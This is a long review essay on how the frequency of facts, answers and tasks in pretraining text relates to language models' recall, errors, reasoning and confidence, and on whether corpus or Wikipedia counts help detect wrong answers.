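Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It also helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, reducing the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5.

Thinking first helps models recall even facts that can't be worked out by logic, such as a bassist's name. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, when thinking about related things can bring it back. They also found that the models answered more consistently when they thought first, which counts against the explanation that thinking just makes answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. Some of the recovered answers may still be educated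 guesses, as those for facts the models had not encoded probably are.

The strongest models could recall between 10% and 20% of the facts only by thinking, which takes more computation. Ideally, a model would think longer only when necessary, but that requires some sign that its first answer is unreliable. Low data support might be such a sign.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

A model that has stored a fact but fails to produce it may still contain traces of the right answer while giving a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such traces in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 PopQA questions for each. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they applied three *readers*, methods of decoding a layer's contents into words, to the middle and later layers. For a question about Cecco's birthplace, a reader would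 have to rank the first token of "Siena" above those of up to eight other birthplaces.

The readers found the right token for 23% to 43% of the questions on which the model preferred a wrong first token, depending on the model and the reader. With eight alternatives, chance would give about 11%, and a control reader trained on random labels scored 10% to 15%. All three readers succeeded on the same question in only 10% to 16% of these failures, so they often found the right token for different questions.

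Common words start with an advantage in a model's final scores, but this explains at most a small part of why the model chooses the wrong token. The advantage favored the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures. Yet when Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with word frequency from the model's final state, the right token won in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures. A random change of the same size made the right token win in 0.5% to 2.1%.

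Most failures seemed to occur because the right token had too little support of its own. Raising its support to the level typical of the model's correct answers made the model choose it in 83% to 92% of failures, but the model then completed the full answer correctly in only 31% to 38% of cases. Failures in which a reader could find the right token were no easier to repair than others. This is not a practical fix, since it requires knowing the answer.

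A further test supports the idea that the prompt affects access. For each model, the researchers found 18 to 45 cases in which it answered a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another. They copied part of the model's internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one. The model then favored the correct token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when they copied the state from a different question.

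Experiments on learning new facts after pretraining also suggest that a model can retain a fact it no longer produces. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned a series of facts from repeated statements. It later failed to give some of these facts in answer to any question, yet their statements kept about 69% of the log probability they had gained when the model learned them. The model's wrong answers mostly gave the newest fact.

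*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a case in which training on new facts made a model's recall of old ones collapse and then return, although the old facts never appeared again. The recovered knowledge must have survived the collapse, so some apparent forgetting is a loss of access, at least when it is caused by later training on new facts.

### Hard to reach or never learned

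When a model gets a long-tail question wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but have trouble recalling it. In both cases, the fact is rare in the pretraining data. More thinking or a better prompt can help the model recall a fact it has learned, but one it never learned has to come from a search or another person.

How often each case occurs probably depends on how rare the fact is. Calderon and colleagues warn that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that their results may not hold elsewhere. Developers probably prioritize Wikipedia in training, so even its least viewed pages are not the extreme tail. Cecco has an encyclopedia article, so a large model has probably stored his birthplace. It is much less likely to have stored the birthplace of a poet mentioned only in a regional dictionary of biography.

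The study also doesn't show how rare a fact must be in the training data before models start failing to store it. It ranks facts by page views, which are almost useless for ordering obscure subjects. Its least viewed fifth may therefore mix facts that appear in hundreds of documents with facts that appear in only two or three, and the group's 94.5% encoding rate could hide a much lower rate for the rarest facts.

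## Questions on which support is a poor guide

A language model may correctly name the country of a village that rarely appears in its training data, yet pick the wrong musician in a question about Eric Clapton, who appears often. A system that defers whenever data support is low would defer unnecessarily on the first question and answer the second incorrectly. It would also need a policy for questions like "What is 23 times 18?" or "Will this novel win a prize?", because it is unclear what to count for them.

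### Answers a model can guess

Models answered PopQA's questions about countries well even when the subject was obscure, and *When Not to Trust Language Models* suggests that they use clues in the name. A model trained on no text about a village can still guess Germany if the name ends in "-hausen". Models also tended to be accurate on questions about which sport someone plays, and their accuracy was only weakly linked to the person's popularity. On questions about authors and directors, larger models were less accurate and the link to popularity was stronger, presumably because a film's title gives little clue to who directed it.

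Models can also guess well when a relation has few possible answers. They often answered "red" when asked what color something is, a guess that relies only on red being a common answer.

In EntityQuestions, another set of questions built from a database, the subject's name sometimes contains the answer. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. Many of the least popular subjects had names like this, so accuracy on capitals was high for obscure subjects, lower for moderately popular ones, and high again for famous ones. A rule that deferred whenever page views were low would defer on some of the easiest questions in the set.

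A simple formula shows why guessing flattens the trend. If *k* is the share of facts that a model recalls, and *g* is the share of the remaining questions on which it guesses correctly, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) · g

Suppose a model recalls 10% of facts about obscure subjects and 60% of facts about famous ones, and guesses the rest. If 2% of its guesses are right, as might happen with directors, its accuracy is 12% on obscure subjects and 61% on famous ones. If 80% are right, as might happen with countries, its accuracy is 82% on obscure subjects and 92% on famous ones. Support predicts recall equally well in both cases, but for countries recall has little effect on accuracy.

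A correct guess is as good as a recalled fact when the only decision is whether to defer, but guesses fail on exceptions. GPT-3 answered "France" to a PopQA question about which country Pierre is in, meaning the capital of South Dakota. When a name suggests the wrong answer, the model has to recall the fact, so support matters much more for Pierre than for a village with a typical German name. *When Not to Trust Language Models* sets a separate popularity threshold for each relation, which accounts for the difference between countries and directors but not between Pierre and the village.

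### Popular wrong answers

Guessing the most common answer also produces errors. Ni and colleagues analyzed the wrong answers that six models gave when asked who directed a film, who performed a song, or what city a basketball player was born in. They measured each answer's popularity by its number of sitelinks. Depending on the topic, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct answer. For the five open models, the share ranged from 44% to 79%.

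If a model's wrong answers were picked at random from the correct answers to other questions on the same topic, about half of them would be more popular than the right answer. The open models' shares for films and songs, 44% to 64%, are not far from that baseline. When ChatGPT named the wrong director, its answer was typically much less popular than the right one. The wrong directors had articles in a median of 5 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 21 for the right ones.

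Birthplaces provide better evidence that popular names attract errors. The open models' shares were 69% to 79%, and the cities that ChatGPT wrongly named had articles in a median of 186 language editions, against 75 for the correct cities. ChatGPT named only about 1,150 different cities in its 8,667 wrong answers. It got 35% of the birthplaces right, against 94% of the directors, so it seems to default to well-known cities when it lacks information about the player. This is the same strategy as answering red to every color question, but it works much less well when there are thousands of possible answers.

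On questions about films and songs, models also tended to be more confident in a wrong answer when more Wikipedia articles mentioned it together with the question's subject. Ni and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, after allowing for how popular the answer and the subject each were on their own. The correlation was positive in all six models for films (0.18 to 0.50) and songs (0.14 to 0.66), and ChatGPT had the highest value for both. It did not weaken as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. For basketball players it was close to zero, perhaps because players and cities share so few articles that the counts hardly vary.

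A wrong answer that often appears with the subject is hard to catch, because both its count and the model's confidence suggest that it is right. Such answers were fairly rare for films and songs, at least in the open models, where only about 5% to 16% of wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. The median wrong answer on these topics shared at most one article with the subject, while the median correct answer shared between 11 and 56. For birthplaces, 33% to 47% of wrong answers appeared with the player more often than the true city did. A low co-occurrence count for the model's answer is therefore a good warning sign for directors and performers but a poor one for birthplaces.

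### An experiment with fictional people

Ni and colleagues found only correlations, and they counted Wikipedia articles because they had no access to the models' training text. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether exposure itself changes a model's answers. They invented 50 pairs of people, giving each pair four shared facts and one that distinguished the two people. They then trained three existing models further on text about these people, updating only the last four blocks of layers.

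A dose between 0 and 1 controlled how unevenly the training text repeated the shared facts. One shared fact appeared more often with the first person, and another appeared more often with the second. Since the facts were true of both people, which one a question mentions should not affect which person a model prefers. The table shows how much the choice of fact changed that preference, as a difference in log probability per token.

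| Dose | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 0.25 | 0.055 | 0.013 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.014 | 0.095 |
| 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0.285 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.064 | 0.564 |

All three models shifted probability toward the person whom the training text had linked to the fact more often, and the shift grew with the dose. At the highest dose, the relative probability of the two names changed by a factor of about 1.8 per token in Ministral 3, but only 1.07 in Llama 3.2.

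This is causal evidence, because the researchers set the exposure themselves and the facts were equally true of both people. It does not show that frequency causes many errors in practice, because the experiment retrained part of a finished model instead of repeating pretraining, and it measured a change in preference, not how often the model chose the wrong person. A shift as small as the one in Llama 3.2 would change only answers that were already almost tied.

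### Knowing the facts and choosing wrongly

The question about Clapton, from the same paper, asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that text about Warner Bros. Records may mention Clapton more often than Stewart. If so, naming the label would steer the model toward Clapton even though both men recorded for it.

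Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of such errors. They describe a model as choosing between a *shortcut*, a frequent association that leads to the wrong answer, and a rarer association that leads to the right one. In simplified form, they derive:

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ F(shortcut) / F(correct)

Here F is how often each association appears in the pretraining text, and ≳ means "at least roughly". Their example is the question of which physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. A huge amount of text links relativity to Einstein, but very little mentions that Fermi had nothing to do with it, so the formula predicts that a model will favor Einstein.

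The derivation depends on the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. If the word "not" has no effect, frequency must decide the answer. Hu and colleagues say that the assumption fits cases in which the competing cues rarely appear together in training, so the model has not learned how to weigh them against each other.

Eight model setups answered 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. In each question, a description fitted both people until a final fact ruled one out. The error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, so even the worst setup usually took account of the final fact. A model that chose the wrong scientist had often answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. In those cases, data support for the facts could not have predicted the error, because the model could recall them.

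Hu and colleagues found similar errors in 500 questions about everyday choices. One asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which is usually sensible over that distance but leaves the car at home. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers chose the tempting cues from a collection of human word associations, not from counts of training text, so the results show that models take shortcuts but don't show that frequency is the reason.

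A strong association between a name and a keyword is not in itself a sign of error. Tong and colleagues had a model describe each of the two scientists in a question, and measured how much more often it mentioned a keyword when describing the scientist whose profile the keyword came from. The difference averaged 34 percentage points for questions the model got wrong and 32 for those it got right. Pairs of keywords that favored opposite answers were slightly more common in wrong responses, at 19% of all pairs, than in right ones, at 14%. Counting how often one name appears with one keyword can't detect such a conflict.

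### More text about a subject, less precise statements

Popularity can also mislead when the model selects which facts to state. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted models to list all the facts they could about a subject, then checked the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. *Precision* is the share of a model's statements that the sources support, and *recall* is the share of the sources' facts that appear in the model's list. The table gives precision for 600 subjects, grouped by the number of statements about each in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

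| Wikidata statements about the subject | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 69% | 37% | 46% |
| 20 to 49 | 64% | 43% | 43% |
| 50 or more | 62% | 48% | 43% |

GPT-5.4's precision fell from 69% to 62% as subjects became more popular, while its recall rose from 34% to 47%. DeepSeek's precision rose, and Llama's stayed roughly the same. Each figure comes from 500 statements, with a margin of error of at least four percentage points, but a seven-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

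The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 included more obscure facts when its lists were longer. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for a very popular subject and only 5 to 10 for a less popular one. A model listing five facts about Cecco can keep to those it recalls most reliably, but by the eightieth fact about Dante it is describing his mother and minor acquaintances, who appear in far less text.

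GPT-5.4 may also be more likely to decline to answer when a subject is unfamiliar, which would raise its precision on obscure subjects. It correctly returned an empty list for 78 of 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", compared with 57 for DeepSeek and 9 for Llama.

Lower precision does not necessarily mean more false statements, either. In the study's main experiment, with 20 models, the sources contradicted only 7% of the sampled statements and left 44% undecided. The program judged each statement against just ten short passages, which may well omit a true but minor fact about a famous person. The result is a good reason not to trust every statement about a famous subject, but weak evidence that GPT-5.4 makes more mistakes about famous subjects than about obscure ones.

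### Comparisons and arithmetic

Some questions require a model to work out the answer. To answer "Which is larger, France or Brazil?", a model must know two areas and compare them, and that comparison may never appear in the training text. Both areas are well documented, so support for the separate facts gives no reason to doubt the answer.

However, the relative frequency of the two names can matter. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with solved comparisons. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country they had seen more often. France has about three times as many mentions as Brazil in the researchers' corpus, so a model using this rule would wrongly choose France. The models later chose by position in the question, and began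 to compare the values only if solved comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the text.

Choosing the more frequent name has some basis, since larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions was 0.62). When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the early preference for frequent names almost vanished, which shows that the uneven frequencies caused it. With ordinary text, the preference faded during training but never disappeared, and late in training the models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name. OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the phases in the same order, though some comparisons skipped a phase.

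Arithmetic is a purer case, because a rule gives the answer to every question. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether accuracy still depends on how often the numbers appear in the training text. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" and counted how often the first number appeared in its training corpus. They then compared the most frequent tenth of these numbers with the least frequent tenth:

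gap = accuracy(most frequent 10%) − accuracy(least frequent 10%)

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right overall, and the gap was 78 percentage points. For addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the least frequent of these numbers appeared millions of times, so none is rare in the ordinary sense.

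The gap was also large for most conversions between units of time, such as minutes to seconds, but not for decades to years. With eight solved examples, GPT-J got 99.6% of the decade conversions right and the gap was zero. Converting decades to years only requires putting a zero at the end of the number, so the model had probably learned a rule that works for any number. Frequency seems to matter most when a model has only partly learned a procedure.

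Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the gap. It could also arise because the most frequent numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that they could read a number's value almost perfectly from a model's first internal representation of it. The precision of these representations explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the representations reduced the errors. Perhaps models represent frequent numbers more precisely, which would connect the two findings. Either way, GPT-J is an old, small model, and a current assistant can use a calculator.

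### Familiar tasks and probable answers

Frequency has two further effects on rule-based tasks with words. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that, because language models learn by predicting text, they would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer. It also predicted a smaller effect from the probability of the input.

A shift cipher illustrates the prediction. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so anyone who knows the number can decode the message letter by letter. If the message is "the cat sat on the mast", a model may decode most of it correctly but write "mat" instead of "mast", because that is how such a sentence usually ends.

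In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the correct answer was improbable, on ciphers and on three other tasks, such as reversing a list of words.

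The researchers also compared common tasks with rare variants, such as forming an acronym from the first letter of each word versus the second. Five earlier models did much worse on the rare variants, but o1 did about equally well on both, scoring 100% and 99.9% on acronyms. Some of the difference returned on harder tests. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also used far more tokens on the rare acronym task, despite the similar scores.

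Later reasoning models are much stronger, so they probably get nearly all such questions right. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that the effect would then show up mainly on harder tasks or in how long a model reasons. If so, task frequency might still help predict how much reasoning a question needs, even when it no longer predicts whether the answer is right.

Grammar is similar, since a rule applies to rare words as well as common ones. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests how well models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with common and rare words. On one set of passive sentences, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 80% with common words to 66% with the rarest. On sentences with causative verbs, as in "She broke the glass", average accuracy was 74% with both the common and the rarest words. *FreqBLiMP* warns against treating such drops simply as a loss of grammatical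 knowledge, because a model also has to know which constructions a particular verb allows. That is closer to a fact about the verb than to a general rule, and a model may not have seen a rare verb often enough to learn it.

### What reasoning draws on

If counting names does not suit reasoning questions, one alternative is to estimate which documents influence the answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) did this for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It used *influence functions*, which estimate how much the probability of a model's answer would change if a given training document had carried slightly more weight. It ranked 5 million documents by influence for 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as calculating the slope of a line between two points.

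The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Each question also depended largely on its own set of documents. This fits the idea of data support well, since the documents that matter are mostly those about the particular fact.

The answers to the mathematical questions, by contrast, almost never appeared among the most influential documents, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, and the most influential documents for slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on answers to factual questions.

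Data support for a slope question might therefore mean the number of documents that show how to calculate slopes. This count would be the same for every slope question, so it could help a system decide which types of question to defer, but not which slope questions. The gap between 23 and 24 in multiplication suggests that questions of one type can differ in difficulty, at least for a weak model. A system might need one count for the procedure and another for the numbers or words in the question.

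The evidence for counting documents that show a procedure is narrow. The mathematical tasks were simple, and the models already scored at least 80% on them. The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training text. Ruis and colleagues also did not test whether accuracy is higher on tasks whose procedure appears in more documents, which a measure of support would have to predict.

### Forecasts and judgments

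The training text does not contain the answer to a forecasting question, because the event has not happened yet. If someone asks whether a new translation of Cecco's sonnets will sell out within a year, the model has to rely on what usually happens to such books. Support could mean at least three things in this case.

One is the number of similar cases, such as earlier translations of minor poets whose sales someone reported. More cases allow a better estimate of how often such books sell out. If *p* is the true share and *n* the number of cases, the typical error of the estimate is:

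standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 30% of such books sell out, a rate estimated from 10 cases is typically off by about 14 percentage points, and one estimated from 1,000 cases by about 1.4. But unless something sets this book apart, the best prediction is still that it won't sell out, which is right 70% of the time however many cases the model has seen. More support makes a factual answer more likely to be right, but for forecasts of this kind it may only make the stated probability more accurate. A study would have to measure calibration to detect that benefit, because checking only whether the predictions came true could miss it entirely.

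Counting similar cases also requires deciding which cases are similar. The relevant cases might be translations of medieval poetry, all poetry, or all books from the same publisher, and each choice gives a different count and perhaps a different share. For Cecco's birthplace, people could disagree about how to count the documents, but the fact they should support is clear.

Support could instead mean the amount of text on the topic, which is easier to count. Smith and colleagues found that the number of works on a topic helps predict the quality of a model's references, but references are facts that a model can recall. A large amount of text about a topic does not necessarily make it predictable. Share prices are widely written about, for example, but next week's prices remain very hard to forecast. In the car wash question, plentiful advice about short distances leads to the wrong answer.

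The third option is to count examples of the type of task, such as documents in which someone makes a forecast, explains it and later reports the outcome. This is plausible because procedural documents influence how models do mathematics. But no forecasting method works for every question in the way that the method for calculating a slope works for every pair of points with different horizontal positions.

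A question of judgment, such as which of two translations of a sonnet is better, may have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. Researchers could measure agreement with experts instead. Support might then be the number of critics who have compared the two translations.

None of the studies discussed here tests forecasts or judgments. Ni and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to tasks that need a lot of reasoning, and Razeghi and colleagues expect even choosing which terms to count for commonsense reasoning to be hard. A first test could use forecasts with known outcomes and an open model whose training text ends before those outcomes. The researchers would need to choose their rule for counting similar cases before running the test, because if they tried enough rules, one would probably fit the results by chance.

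## What counts add to a model's own confidence

Most comparisons of data support with confidence use factual questions, where it is fairly clear what to count. A model already assigns a probability to its answer, so a count is useful only if it gives further information about whether that answer is right. If *c* is the confidence and *n* is the count, the count is redundant when this holds for every *c* and *n*:

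P(right | c, n) = P(right | c)

The earlier example of 100 questions about poets does not meet this condition. The model gave every answer a confidence of 0.6, but 90% of its answers about famous poets were right, compared with 30% of its answers about minor ones. A count that separated the two groups would therefore add information.

The confidence in that example was perfectly calibrated, so a count can add information even when calibration is good. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that calibration controls the average error and can hide larger errors in subgroups, such as questions about less popular subjects. In one test, ordinary recalibration slightly increased a measure of the error within subgroups, from 0.95 to 1.14, while a method that works on subgroups removed that error.

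### Confidence comes from the same text

A count would be redundant if the model's confidence were already low wherever text was scarce. Ni and colleagues found that confidence partly follows counts. Across right and wrong answers, the rank correlation between confidence and the number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both the subject and the model's answer was 0.17 to 0.60 for films and 0.36 to 0.61 for songs, after controlling for popularity.

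However, models can also be highly confident in wrong answers that are familiar, and training them to judge their own accuracy may not cure this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They then tested whether the predictions followed accuracy or just the concentration of the model's answers:

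concentration = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the *M* options, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, the concentration is 0.88, whether or not the favored option is right.

After training, the predictions' correlation with accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for estimates that the models stated in words before training. But on science and medical topics absent from the training questions, the predictions followed concentration more closely than they followed accuracy. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained on medical questions never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, even though it reliably picked a wrong option on many questions. Its predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly only on arithmetic, where the test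 topics were much closer to the training topics.

A signal from outside the model could be most useful for catching errors that the model repeats confidently. However, Yax and colleagues did not test counts, and a familiar wrong answer may well have a high count too.

### The popularity of the subject

*Attention Satisfies* (2023), which introduced the question sets that Ni and colleagues later adapted, made an early comparison of confidence and popularity in three Llama 2 models. The questions were about films, songs, basketball players and football teams, and each subject's popularity was measured by its number of sitelinks. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better than popularity did in all 12 combinations of model and question set, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 for confidence and 0.55 to 0.77 for popularity.

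This is unsurprising because a film is equally popular whether the model names the right director or the wrong one. A weaker signal can still add information to confidence, but the study did not test popularity and confidence together.

### Counting word sequences

Zhang and colleagues combined counts with the model's own confidence. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens is public. They took questions from TriviaQA, from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions without supporting text) and from CoQA, in which the model reads a passage and usually copies a short answer from it. They counted how often the corpus contained each sequence of one to five tokens from the question, shorter sequences from the answer, and the whole answer. They then averaged the counts for each sequence length.

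Such averages are only loosely related to data support. The paper's example question asks which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on February 21, 1848. The three-token sequence "Manifesto" occurs about 1.6 million times in the corpus, and "21, 1848" about 4,600 times. The most common sequence dominates the average, and neither count measures how often text names Marx and Engels as the authors.

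On their own, the question's counts had an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open and were no better than chance on CoQA. The average log probability of the answer's tokens did better than any count. Very common answers were often wrong, apparently because they included stock phrases and text copied from the prompt.

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was wrong. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over five ways of splitting the data. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

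| | Log probability, one threshold | Log probability, decision tree | Counts added, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are small. On NQ-Open, the decision tree with counts beat the tree without them by 14 percentage points and a single threshold by 8.5. The 8.5-point gain is a fairer estimate of what the counts add, because the tree without them did worse than the threshold. This estimate is still very uncertain, since the standard deviation of accuracy over the five splits was 12.6 points for the threshold and 5.7 for the tree with counts. The reported NQ-Open accuracies are all multiples of 1/165, which suggests that each test set contained only 33 questions.

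There are other reasons to doubt the NQ-Open result. The model sometimes just repeated the label that introduces each question in the prompt. The counts helped the classifier catch these outputs, but a simple text filter could do the same. The classifiers with counts also received the log probability of the question, which is not a count and may explain part of the gain. With looser answer scoring, adding the counts raised the tree's accuracy from 50.1% to 61.0% for the larger model but lowered it from 60.2% to 55.1% for the smaller one.

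Exact matching also misses most paraphrases. In NQ-Open, 44% of the five-token sequences in the questions never occur in the corpus, and neither do 55% of the key phrases that GPT-4o extracted, including "completion of tower of london". The corpus surely contains text about when builders finished the Tower of London, so a count of zero for one wording is weak evidence that the fact is missing.

### Counting the subject with the model's answer

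Ni and colleagues found a clearer gain from counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer the model gave. They used the same six models (ChatGPT and five open ones) and the same questions about films, songs and birthplaces as in their analysis of wrong answers. For each model and question set, they trained a small neural network on half the answers and tested it on the other half.

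The network takes the confidence *c*, here the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the count *n*. It has three hidden layers, with 128, 64 and 32 units, and produces a probability *P* that the answer is right:

P = σ(f(c, n))

Here *f* is the network and σ is the sigmoid function. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)], where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This loss heavily penalizes a high *P* for a wrong answer.

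The researchers then chose a cutoff using the training half, accepted the test answers above it and rejected the others. If a model got fewer than 25% or more than 75% of a question set right, they first removed answers at random from the larger group, correct or incorrect, until the two groups were equal. The table gives averages over all the models and question sets.

| | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Correct accept-or-reject decisions |
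|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.356 | 0.839 | 77.08% |
| Network given confidence alone | 0.052 | 0.840 | 77.08% |
| Network given confidence and count | 0.050 | 0.877 | 82.62% |

A network given both the model's confidence and the count nearly eliminates the calibration error, but a network given confidence alone removes almost as much of it. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from training a network on answers already marked right or wrong, which corrects the scale of the confidence but barely changes the order of the answers.

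The count instead improves discrimination. The share of pairs in which a wrong answer ranked above a right one fell from 16% to 12%, and incorrect decisions fell by about a quarter. The gain was similar on each model's natural mix of right and wrong answers, where AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.876 and correct decisions from 86.29% to 89.71%, though calibration error also rose slightly, from 0.031 to 0.041.

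In the paper's most striking result, adding the count and the popularity of the subject and answer lowered the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254. But the same control, a standard method called isotonic regression that only rescales confidence, lowered it to 0.305, so most of the drop is possible without counts too.

Ni and colleagues also compared answers of similar confidence, which comes closest to testing the condition at the start of this section. They sorted each open model's answers into four groups by confidence. Within the groups, right answers appeared with the subject in more articles than wrong answers, on average 10 to 16 more for films and 12 to 32 more for songs. Confidence still varies a little within each group, but the differences are good evidence that the count adds information beyond confidence on these questions.

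### New models, new relations and birthplaces

Developers may not have enough marked answers to train a separate network for every model and type of question, so it matters whether a network trained for one also works for others. When the researchers trained the network on one model's answers and applied it to another model's answers to the same question set, adding the count raised the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.861.

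The gain was smaller when the network was trained on one question set and applied to another. Adding the count raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.845 and correct decisions from 80.37% to 81.14%, but it also raised the calibration error from 0.137 to 0.147. How strongly a given count supports an answer depends on the relation. When ChatGPT was right, the median number of shared articles was 18 for a song and its performer but only three for a player and his birthplace, so a cutoff learned from songs would reject many correct birthplaces.

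Nearly all the improvement came from films and songs. Adding the count raised correct decisions from 81.9% to 89.5% for films and from 80.7% to 88.4% for songs, but only from 68.7% to 69.9% for birthplaces. For birthplaces, decisions based on the count alone were correct 62.0% of the time, worse than those based on confidence alone. This fits the earlier finding that a wrong city often appears in more articles with a player than his birthplace does.

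The popularity of the city the model named helped more than the count, raising correct decisions on birthplaces to 71.6%. But ChatGPT's wrong cities tended to be more famous than its right ones, with articles in a median of 186 language editions of Wikipedia against 132, while Llama 3's wrong cities tended to be less famous (149 against 191). Distrusting famous cities would therefore help with ChatGPT but hurt with Llama 3.

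### Exposure or a fact check?

The large gain on films and songs may come from the count acting as a fact check rather than a measure of exposure. A Wikipedia article about a film usually names the director, so a right answer usually has a count of at least one, while the open models' wrong answers typically had a count of zero or one. For films, the count alone gave the correct decision 87.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for confidence. A count this accurate probably works partly by showing that Wikipedia doesn't connect the two names, rather than that the model has seen little text about them.

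The distinction matters for a model that can't look anything up and so has to estimate its own support, but it hardly matters for a system that can search Wikipedia. Ni and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they had the models estimate the counts themselves.

A fact check based on shared articles may also work worse on stronger models, if their mistakes are more plausible. ChatGPT, the most accurate model in the study, gave wrong answers that shared a median of two articles with the film and 4.5 with the song. Adding the count raised its share of correct decisions by only 1.6 percentage points on films and 3.3 on songs. One model from 2023 is weak evidence about newer ones, but this result is a reason not to expect the average gain from a current model.

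### Why the two studies disagree

Confidence alone gave about 77% correct decisions, both on Zhang and colleagues' TriviaQA questions and on average in Ni and colleagues' experiment. Adding counts raised this to about 78% for Zhang and colleagues and about 83% for Ni and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues searched the models' training text, while Ni and colleagues used Wikipedia as a proxy, so access to the training text can't explain the larger gain.

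The more likely reason is what they counted. The words of a question have the same counts whether the model answers correctly or not, so those counts may help identify hard questions but can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The count of the answer alone doesn't help either, because "Florence" is common in the corpus whether or not Cecco was born there. A count of how often the subject and the answer appear together does depend on whether text connects them.

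Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, give an example using the 4-trillion-token training corpus of the OLMo 2 models. In one question, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The director is Xawery Żuławski and his mother is Małgorzata Braunek, but the model answered Anna Żuławski. The shared surname makes that answer plausible, but the names Xawery Żuławski and Anna Żuławski never appear together in the corpus.

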